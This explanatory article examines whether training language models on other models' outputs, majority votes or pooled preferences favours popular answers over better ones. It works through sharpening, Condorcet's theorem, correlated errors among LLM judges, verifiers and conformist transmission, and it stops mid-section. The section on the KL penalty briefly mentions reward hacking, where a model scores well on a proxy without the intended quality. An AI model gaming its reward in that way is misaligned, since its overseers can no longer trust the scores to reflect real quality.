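# Whether models trained on other models' outputs or pooled preferences drift toward popular answers over better ones

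## What does it mean for a model to favour the popular answer over the better one?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on text that people wrote. After that, they increasingly use answers from another model, answers that most of the model's own attempts agree on, and people's pooled choices between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these later stages.

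Other models' outputs and pooled preferences mostly record what is common or what people like, which is not the same as what is good. Training on them might therefore push models towards popular answers at the expense of rarer, better ones. This concern combines several changes that can happen separately. A model's answers may lose variety, the most common answer may take a larger share, and the answers may get worse on average. Answers can also become less varied while improving on average.

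### The basic terms

A model asked the same question a hundred times will often give several different answers. Its *output distribution* for that question is the set of possible answers with the probability of each. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats a model as a map from a prompt to probabilities over responses. The model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *mode* is the most probable answer.

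*Temperature* is a sampling setting that controls how lopsided the distribution is. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) write the probability of option i as exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all options j, where z is the network's raw score for an option and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the learned probabilities are unchanged. Near 0, the most likely token gets almost all the probability, and above 1, unlikely tokens gain probability (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Dividing the scores by T is equivalent to raising each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one, so a temperature of ½ squares the probabilities before rescaling.

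*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may train on only the teacher's final answers or on its full probabilities, which contain more information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one far higher than it assigns "carrot". The ratio contains information about which classes resemble each other. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student may match its teacher's test score and still lose the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative answers.

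A *majority vote* samples several answers to one question and keeps the most frequent. Developers can also train a model with a *majority-vote reward*, which rewards each sample that matches the most frequent answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement among samples as one of the rewards that need no human judge.

*Preference data* record which of two or more answers someone liked better. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model writes two answers to a query and a human annotator chooses one. A *reward model* is another model that learns from those choices to score any answer, so training can continue without a person reading every answer. Yang and colleagues caution that these scores are still proxies for the intended goal.

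A model that trains against a proxy can learn to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two distributions are) limits this by subtracting an amount from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the starting model, or reference model. A weight, beta, scales the penalty, and a large beta keeps the model close to the reference model. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty serves to prevent reward hacking, where a model scores well without the quality the scores are meant to measure, and to preserve the model's command of language.

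### Popular, majority-preferred and better

Suppose a visitor asks a hundred locals for the quickest way from the station to the hospital. Sixty name the bus, thirty the tram and ten a footpath through the park. The visitor then shows everyone the three suggestions side by side, and most people pick the tram. When the visitor times all three, the footpath is quickest.

The bus is the *popular answer* because it makes up a large share of the answers people give, whatever its merits. The tram is the *majority-preferred answer* because most people choose it when they compare the options, although fewer than a third came up with it. The footpath is the *better answer* because it does better when timed with a stopwatch, a standard that doesn't depend on how many people named it.

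That independence is easy to lose when researchers measure language models. Perplexity, a common score for generated text, is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. Lower scores count as better, so perplexity rewards ordinary text. In the experiments of *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026), concentrating a text generator's probabilities on its most likely outputs steadily improved perplexity, but the variety of three-word sequences fell and a measure of overall resemblance to real text dropped sharply.

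### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a model gives the three routes as often as the locals do, with A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. If the routes score 6, 7 and 9 for quality on the independent standard, the mean quality of the model's answers is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.6.

Squaring the shares gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by that total gives new shares of about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and mean quality falls to 6.26. But squaring takes no account of quality. In a town where the bus is quickest, and the quality scores are therefore 9, 7 and 6, squaring raises the mean from 8.1 to 8.54.

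By contrast, a rule that draws two answers and keeps the better one does take quality into account. With the original qualities, it keeps C whenever at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It keeps A only if both draws are A, with probability 0.36, and keeps B with the remaining probability of 0.45. Mean quality rises to 7.02. The table adds two more extreme rules and shows the effect of each in both towns.

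| Rule | Shares of A, B, C (%) if quality is 6, 7, 9 | Mean quality | Shares of A, B, C (%) if quality is 9, 7, 6 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shares alone | 60, 30, 10 | 6.60 | 60, 30, 10 | 8.10 |
| Square and rescale | 78, 20, 2 | 6.26 | 78, 20, 2 | 8.54 |
| Always give the mode | 100, 0, 0 | 6.00 | 100, 0, 0 | 9.00 |
| Keep the better of two draws | 36, 45, 19 | 7.02 | 84, 15, 1 | 8.67 |
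| Keep the best of ten draws | 1, 34, 65 | 8.30 | 100, 0, 0 | 9.00 |

With the original qualities, keeping the best of ten nearly eliminates A and gives C about two thirds of the output. Variety falls and the old majority collapses, but the answers are much better. A study that measured only variety would report this as damage.

### Copying, chance loss, sharpening and selection on quality

Training can do four different things to the shares, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

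**Copying** keeps the answers' shares at 60, 30 and 10. This is the target of ordinary training on text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a model that minimises cross-entropy (the standard penalty for giving low probability to the training text) recovers the source's next-token probabilities if it can represent them, and the closest available approximation if it can't. So training on another model's output does not in itself favour the popular answer. But a model may not answer in proportion to the shares it has learned. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, contrasts a model that states a fact as often as its training text does with one that always states whatever most of that text says. Given the same shares, the second model would always answer A. To show copying, researchers therefore have to sample the source and the student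 many times at temperature 1 and compare the shares of common and rare answers in each.

**Chance loss** comes from finite samples. Riis notes that an answer with share p is missing from M samples with probability (1 − p)^M. If C has a 10 percent share, ten samples miss it about 35 percent of the time, and fifty samples miss it about 0.5 percent of the time. C keeps its 10 percent on average because runs with extra copies make up for runs with none. But a student that learns only from a sample without C cannot recover it from that sample. Over repeated rounds such losses accumulate, which is one route to model collapse.

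If chance is the whole cause, the losses should shrink as samples grow, and equally rare answers should be equally likely to be lost, whatever their quality. Le tested this numerically by replacing each trained model with its bare word frequencies, sampling from those, and counting how many rare words survived. For simple models that predict each word from the previous two, this prediction has no adjustable parameter and was never off by more than 0.03, on a scale where 1 means that every rare word survived. A model that loses rare words faster than predicted must itself be adding to the loss, while one that loses them more slowly is getting them from another source.

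**Sharpening** is any change that makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, such as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) detect it by plotting the logarithms of a model's probabilities after training against those before. A slope above 1 means sharpening, and squaring gives a slope of 2. They trained students towards a sharpened version of a teacher's distribution and measured slopes between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on one setting in the training objective, compared with 1.14 for a more ordinary form of distillation. The comparison is needed because a student that faithfully copies a more lopsided teacher will also show a slope above 1 relative to its earlier probabilities, even though the copying itself adds no sharpening.

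Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature token by token. In a two-token example from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves a probability of 0.213 on those that begin with an uncertain token, whereas a temperature of ½ leaves 0.308. The same gap appears if one opening has a probability of 0.4 and two equally likely continuations, and the other has a probability of 0.6 and continuations that split 90 to 10. With temperature, the choice of opening depends only on the openings' own probabilities, 0.4² against 0.6². Squaring whole answers lowers the first opening's share further because its probability is split evenly between two endings. "Popular" can therefore mean a popular next word or a popular complete answer, and these can differ.

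An experiment by Le separates the effect of sharpening from that of chance. He repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on its own samples, keeping only half of them each time. When he kept a random half, coverage of rare words fell to 0.57 of its starting value after ten rounds. When he kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, it fell to 0.05. Both filters discard the same number of samples, so sample size cannot explain the gap. However, preserving more rare words does not always improve a model. In his simpler word-sequence models, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them but made predictions of human text worse, because it also kept the errors around them.

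**Selection on quality** moves the shares according to a score that does not depend on frequency. In the table, sharpening gives 78, 20 and 2 in both towns, while keeping the better of two draws gives 36, 45 and 19 in one and 84, 15 and 1 in the other. The decisive evidence of selection is a rare answer that gains share because it is better. Where the popular answer is also the best, the slope test cannot tell selection from sharpening, because going from 60, 30 and 10 to 84, 15 and 1 produces an almost straight line with a slope of about 2.5. Researchers can also remove selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) has language models rewrite programs repeatedly, with no reward for better ones, to isolate the bias of the rewriting model itself.

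The same training method can favour popular answers or better ones, depending on the reward. Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the reward is the logarithm of the starting model's own probability for the answer. With the penalty weight beta set to 1, the ideal result under Huang and colleagues' formula is exactly the starting model's distribution, squared and renormalised. If only the reward changes, to a check against the correct answer, training selects for quality.

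### When the popular answer is also the better one

Whether sharpening does harm depends on whether the popular answers are also the better ones, and in mathematics they often are. A correct answer can be the most probable single answer and still be less probable than all the wrong answers combined. If the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and twelve wrong ones have 5 percent each, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100 percent raises the right one to 84 percent. Huang and colleagues found the pattern this requires in Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model whose correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that sampling from a sharpened distribution raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 66.8 to 79.2 percent on 250 mathematics problems. *A Critical Look at Power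 Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) adds that accurate sharpening helps only when the starting model is already reasonably good at the task.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, using the same training procedure with different rewards. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct either for answers to which the original model assigned high probability or for correct answers. On the Math-500 test, the model rewarded for probability peaked at 63.5 percent, then fell to 19.6 percent by the end of training. The model rewarded for correctness finished at 66.9 percent. In a larger model, the probability reward kept rising while accuracy first rose and then dropped sharply, so the collapse did not come from a failure to optimise.

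Much of the problem came from answer length. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so the most probable complete answers tend to be short, whether or not they are right. When Mittal and colleagues scored probability over a fixed length instead, the same model ended at 60.0 percent.

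## When does a majority vote pick the better answer?

A majority vote counts answers without checking them, so with enough samples from a model, it returns the answer the model is most likely to give. Voting still often raises accuracy, and Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain why.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

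A majority of five voters is right if three, four or all five of them are. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, those cases have probabilities of 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259 and 0.6⁵ = 0.078, which add up to 0.683. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32 percent.

With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any single wrong answer.

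Independence is the assumption that fails most often. People who hear one another's opinions may adopt the majority view. Samples from a language model don't influence one another, but they come from the same model and tend to be wrong on the same questions. The last column of the table shows the effect for a model that answers two-option questions. It is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest, for an average of 60 percent.

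| Number of votes | Independent voters, each right 60% of the time | Independent voters, each right 40% of the time | One model, right 70% of the time on most questions and 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

With five votes, the model gains as much as the independent voters do. With more votes, its accuracy levels off at 80 percent, because its most common answer is wrong on a fifth of the questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of samples from one model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar limit for any group whose members share a cause of error. However many members vote, the group still gets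 the answer wrong in every case where that cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right.

### What correlated errors do to the gain

Researchers measure this dependence as a correlation, ρ, between voters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all voters always err together. With n voters, the variance of the share of correct votes is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Dividing n by that second factor gives the *effective number of votes*:

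n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts at a problem are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

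The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how accurate the vote is. In the table's last column, the correlation is one sixth, so the effective number stays below six. Yet the model reaches 80 percent accuracy, while a majority vote of seven independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time would reach only 71 percent.

One way to vary a model's attempts at a problem is to give each attempt a different instruction, such as to work backwards or to begin with small cases. *Model Capability Dominates* tested this in a mathematics competition for AI systems, with eight attempts per problem. Different prompts changed the score by about two points at most, while replacing gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

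### How a chess model can outplay the players it copies

The same reasoning explains how a model can do better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. The models had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

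At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best players in its data.

Plain imitation could not have produced this result. A model that perfectly imitates a pool of players chooses each move with the players' average probability of choosing it. Its expected score in any position is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position.

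At a low sampling temperature, a model that imitates several players can be more accurate than their average. For example, suppose two players face positions with four legal moves, one of which is best. Each player knows the best move in half of the positions and guesses at random in the other half, where the other player knows it. Each is therefore right 62.5 percent of the time. In every position, a model that imitates both gives the best move a probability of 62.5 percent and each of the others 12.5 percent. The model is no better than either player at temperature 1, but near temperature zero it picks the best move every time.

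This works only because the wrong guesses differ from one another. Suppose instead that in any position only one of three players knows the best move, and the other two make the same tempting blunder. A model that imitates all three equally gives the blunder a probability of two thirds. At near-zero temperature it always plays the blunder, so it does worse than the players, who are each right a third of the time.

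In the real games, the benefit came from avoiding a few serious errors. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average when the temperature fell from 1 to 0.001, but by more than five points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that the model made fewer errors, and give no evidence that it found solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

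The researchers suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because those players' moves were too similar. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas 1500-rated players have more similar weaknesses. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose, but the researchers compared only three sets of games and did not vary diversity while holding skill constant. A small model that is not given the board position may also struggle to play much above 1500, whatever games it is trained on.

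In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly by training GPT-2 on text from simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts about a world of fictional people and places. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to 20 percent at temperature 1. About twenty experts agree on each true fact, while the other eighty spread their mistakes over many wrong names, so the true answer is the most common one even though most experts are wrong.

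Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share a misconception. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 percent of the time and about medicine 50 percent of the time, and the reverse is true of a doctor. Each is right 70 percent of the time overall. If each writes 80 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that simply imitates the text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent of the time, without any sharpening. The chess proof rules this out only by assuming that all players contribute equally everywhere. In the simulations, a model trained on enough specialists who kept to their own subjects became almost perfectly accurate, even though each specialist knew no more than a tenth of the facts.

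Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that required combining two facts known to different experts. No single expert could answer these, so a vote among them could not help. A larger model, trained on examples that combined facts within a single subject, answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose to more than 60 percent when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step.

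The proof is also limited because it assumes that the imitator has no knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines cases in which a larger model trains on a weaker model's answers and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the larger model already knows things the weaker one does not.

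### How often different models share the same wrong answer

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much less variety in models' errors than the number of models suggests. If a majority vote depends on varied errors, this reduces the apparent advantage of polling several companies' models over sampling one model repeatedly. They used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

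In the smaller set, the pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In the larger set, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

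Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from one benchmark, the three averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. In a wider group of six frontier models, the correlation between models from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as between Google's own models (0.40).

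Numerical estimates leave more room for variety, but models' errors are still correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.91, would be worth 1.1.

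The causes of shared errors are harder to establish. Models may learn the same mistakes from similar text, some questions may mislead any reader, and a faulty answer key would make correct models appear to share an error. Removing suspect answers changed little in the estimation study. To test whether preference training was responsible, Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preference data. The average correlation across six judges built from those models fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That counts against preference training as the sole cause, though training small models for one task only loosely resembles what large developers do.

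### What the shared errors cost a vote

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The nine votes together were about as informative as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent in a simulation where the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

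Kohli counts an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators chose it, and he deliberately sampled both easy and contested items. Some of the errors that models share may therefore be readings that most people reject, rather than answers that fail an independent test.

Tests with firmer answer keys gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On the engineering and biology questions of *BioEVAL* (2026), the five best models together scored 91.1 percent and the best alone scored 90.0. Even without correlated errors, weaker models could outvote the best one, so these comparisons mix the effect of correlated errors with that of unequal skill.

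Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports a much better outcome for voting across models. Liu drew twelve solutions per problem from Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. One method took the most frequent of the twelve answers. Another had Qwen and three models from other developers (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once, then took the majority answer. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen's own vote scored 65.4 percent and the mixed panel scored 72.6 percent. On a 30-problem competition, they scored 36.7 and 56.7 percent. Liu reports that mixed panels also did better in comparisons matched for accuracy, which suggests that the gain did not come only from adding stronger models.

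Liu attributes the difference to the kind of question. Models that err on a mathematics problem tend to give different answers because countless wrong answers are possible, but a multiple-choice question has so few that they tend to pick the same one. His formula for the probability that all the models agree on a wrong answer is the probability that every model errs, multiplied by s^M, where M is the number of models and s is the probability that an erring model gives the common wrong answer. If four models all fail on the same 10 percent of questions, they agree on a wrong answer on 0.6 percent of all questions when s is 0.5, and on 6.6 percent when s is 0.9.

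The measured rates partly support this account. All four models agreed on a wrong answer in 14.3 percent of cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and never on the two 30-problem competitions. But the rate on the olympiad problems was 4.0 percent, slightly above the 3.0 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. On GPQA, the mixed panel's lead of 2.6 points was small enough to be due to chance.

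Choosing the most independent models doesn't always give the most accurate vote. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of older open models. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent, with an effective number of votes of only 1.4. On a harder set of safety judgements, their vote was 68 percent accurate, below their average individual accuracy of 71 percent.

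Unanimous answers can also be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, but they would have been right nearly 100 percent of the time if their errors were independent. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two other recent models by repeating multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. Of the answers that a model gave every time, between 17.8 and 21.5 percent were wrong.

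### When a correct sample loses the vote

A model can produce the right answer in some samples even when the majority answer is wrong. Researchers measure what a vote misses by counting the questions on which at least one sample is correct. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a single solution was right 35.7 percent of the time, the majority answer 45.9 percent, and at least one of the eight solutions 61.4 percent.

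More accurate models leave a smaller gap between how often the majority is right and how often at least one response is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 responses from each of three models to the same 150 questions. The majority was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7 percent. When the majority was wrong, at least one response was still right 43 percent of the time (uncertainty range 32 to 56 percent). In the other cases, no method of choosing among the responses could have helped.

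If a model gives the correct answer 10 percent of the time, that answer has an 81 percent chance of appearing at least once in sixteen samples. But if the model gives a particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, a majority vote will probably pick that one. If the model never gives the correct answer, more sampling won't help, and the answer has to come from another source. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls these cases blind spots and separates them from cases where the correct answer is merely missing from a finite sample, which more sampling can fix.

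This any-sample figure can also overstate models' ability. In the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, 14 points above the majority vote's accuracy. But 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time. The figure is better evidence of ability in mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, though a correct final answer may still follow from faulty reasoning.

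### Checking each answer with a verifier

A verifier evaluates each candidate answer separately, regardless of how many samples agree with it. Where an exact check exists, such as a program that validates formal proofs, the verifier can identify a correct answer even if only one sample contains it.

A verifier that is itself a model makes mistakes, and these do the most harm when correct answers are rare. Suppose one of sixteen samples is correct, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones. On average it accepts 0.9 correct answers and 1.5 wrong ones, so the final pick is still more likely to be wrong.

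Zhao and colleagues compared the majority vote with picking the solution a reward model scored highest. On the 2025 AIME problems, with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, the vote was right 45.9 percent of the time and the reward model's picks 40.4 percent, even though the reward model was about forty times as large as Qwen3-1.7B. With solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the gap widened to 78.7 against 69.6 percent. The reward model beat the vote, 18.6 to 15.4 percent, when Qwen3-1.7B answered without its extended reasoning. A single answer was then right only 10 percent of the time, so the majority carried little information.

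A model is not good at verifying its own answers. In Liu's olympiad test, having a single model score the candidates gave 62.2 percent, while choosing the most common answer gave 65.4 percent. A model that repeatedly uses a wrong method will probably also rate that method as correct when it scores the answers.

Any method that overrides the majority also risks discarding correct answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* weighs these regressions against rescues, in which the method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct minority one. A correct minority answer was available on 9.3 percent of all questions. A method that rescued half of those would gain about 4.7 points, but overturning 6 percent of the correct majority votes would cancel that gain.

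### Training a model to combine solutions

Zhao and colleagues then trained a model, AggLM, to do the choosing. It reads a problem together with eight attempted solutions and writes a final solution, which may adopt one attempt, correct an error or combine parts of several. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it only when its final answer matched the known correct one, whether or not most of the attempts had reached that answer.

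The model's accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. Most sets of eight solutions had a correct majority, so a model trained on all of them could do well by choosing the majority answer. That model scored 46.7 percent on the 2025 AIME, and one trained only on sets with a wrong majority scored 46.1 percent, both little better than the untrained model's 44.9 percent. A model trained on every set with a wrong majority plus half as many with a correct one scored 50.0 percent.

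The table shows each method's accuracy on the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The AggLM model is the same throughout and was trained only on the smaller model's solutions.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7% | 22.8% | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| Highest score from the large reward model | 40.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% | 46.2% |
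| Majority vote of eight | 45.9% | 26.7% | 78.7% | 56.4% |
| AggLM | 50.0% | 32.1% | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| At least one of eight correct | 61.4% | 44.3% | 83.5% | 65.5% |

AggLM beat the majority vote in all four columns and on the 2024 editions of both contests. Across those eight comparisons, it closed between a fifth and just over half of the gap between the vote and the any-sample figure. Each contest has only 30 problems, although Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on sixteen sets of solutions per problem.

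AggLM improved most on the majority vote when even the most frequent answer had few votes, and did about as well as the vote when that answer had many. So there is good evidence that a trained model can find the correct answer when samples are scattered, but much weaker evidence that it can recover one when most samples agree on the same wrong answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find a correct minority answer without a verifier or training. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) defines the rule for two options as picking the one that gets a larger share of votes than people predicted on average.

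Suppose the visitor at the station is now choosing between the bus and the footpath. Seventy of a hundred locals say the bus is quicker, and thirty say the footpath is. The bus voters have never heard of the path and expect 90 percent of people to say the bus. The footpath voters know that few others have found it and expect 80 percent to say the bus. The average prediction for the bus is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent, which leaves 13 percent for the footpath. The footpath actually gets 30 percent, more than predicted, so the rule picks it.

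The rule can also pick the majority's answer. Suppose the bus is quicker, and the thirty footpath voters are enthusiasts who expect only 40 percent of people to say the bus, while the bus voters expect 75 percent. The rule picks the bus because it gets 70 percent of the vote, more than the average prediction of 64.5 percent.

The method works when the people who know the better answer also know about the popular mistake, while those who make the mistake are unaware of the better answer. It fails if the informed minority wrongly assumes that everyone knows what they know. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* tested a related method, which fits a statistical model to the same votes and predictions. Across 490 questions from seven studies of people, this related method made 27 percent fewer errors than majority voting.

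*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied the surprisingly popular rule to language models and found it no better than a majority vote. This version replaces each voter's stated prediction of the others' votes with the probability that one model gives an answer when another has given a particular answer. Those probabilities describe how models' answers correlate, but they leave out what the footpath voters knew, both the better route and the fact that most of their neighbours had missed it.

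## What does research on social learning and conformity show?

A majority vote counts answers that people or models have already formed. In social learning, people form their answers by watching one another, so each answer's share can change from one round to the next. Whether the popular answer gains share depends on how people copy and whether they also use their own evidence.

### Conformist transmission

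Suppose each newcomer to a town copies the route that a randomly chosen resident takes to the hospital. If 40 percent of residents use the footpath, about 40 percent of newcomers will too. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* (2017) uses this kind of model to explain why copying alone does not enlarge a majority.

*Conformist transmission* enlarges a majority because the learner adopts the majority's behaviour with a probability greater than the majority's share. In an example from *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, if 75 percent of a group behave in a certain way, a conformist does the same with a probability above 0.75.

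Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard model in 1985. Each learner observes three random people. If all three do the same thing, the learner copies it. If they split two to one, the learner sides with the two with probability 2/3 + D/3. At D = 0 this is copying in proportion, and at D = 1 the learner always joins the majority of the three. If p is a behaviour's current share, its expected share in the next round is

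p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.4 and D = 0.5, the change is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.024, so the share falls to 37.6 percent after one round, 23 percent after five and 3 percent after ten. The formula doesn't include merit, so the footpath disappears at the same rate whether it is the quickest route or the slowest.

A better behaviour can still spread if people also favour it for its results, but that preference has to outweigh the effect of conformity. Under the formula, a very rare behaviour loses about a fraction D of its share each round. At D = 0.5, the preference would have to roughly double the behaviour's rate of adoption just to keep its share steady.

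*Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* extends the model to three options. If 60 percent of residents take the bus, 30 percent the tram and 10 percent the footpath, one round at D = 1 changes these shares to 68.4, 25.2 and 6.4 percent. If the three routes score 6, 7 and 9 for quality, as in the earlier example, average quality falls from 6.60 to 6.44.

A second version of the model raises each share to a power f and rescales. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that f = 1 leaves the shares alone, while even f = 1.1 eventually drives the most common behaviour to 100 percent. At f = 1.1, a behaviour that starts at 60 percent reaches 74 percent after ten rounds, 94 percent after twenty and 99.9 percent after thirty. At f = 2, each round of conformist transmission squares the shares and rescales them, which is the same sharpening that a temperature of ½ applies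 to a language model's next-token probabilities.

### When following the majority pays

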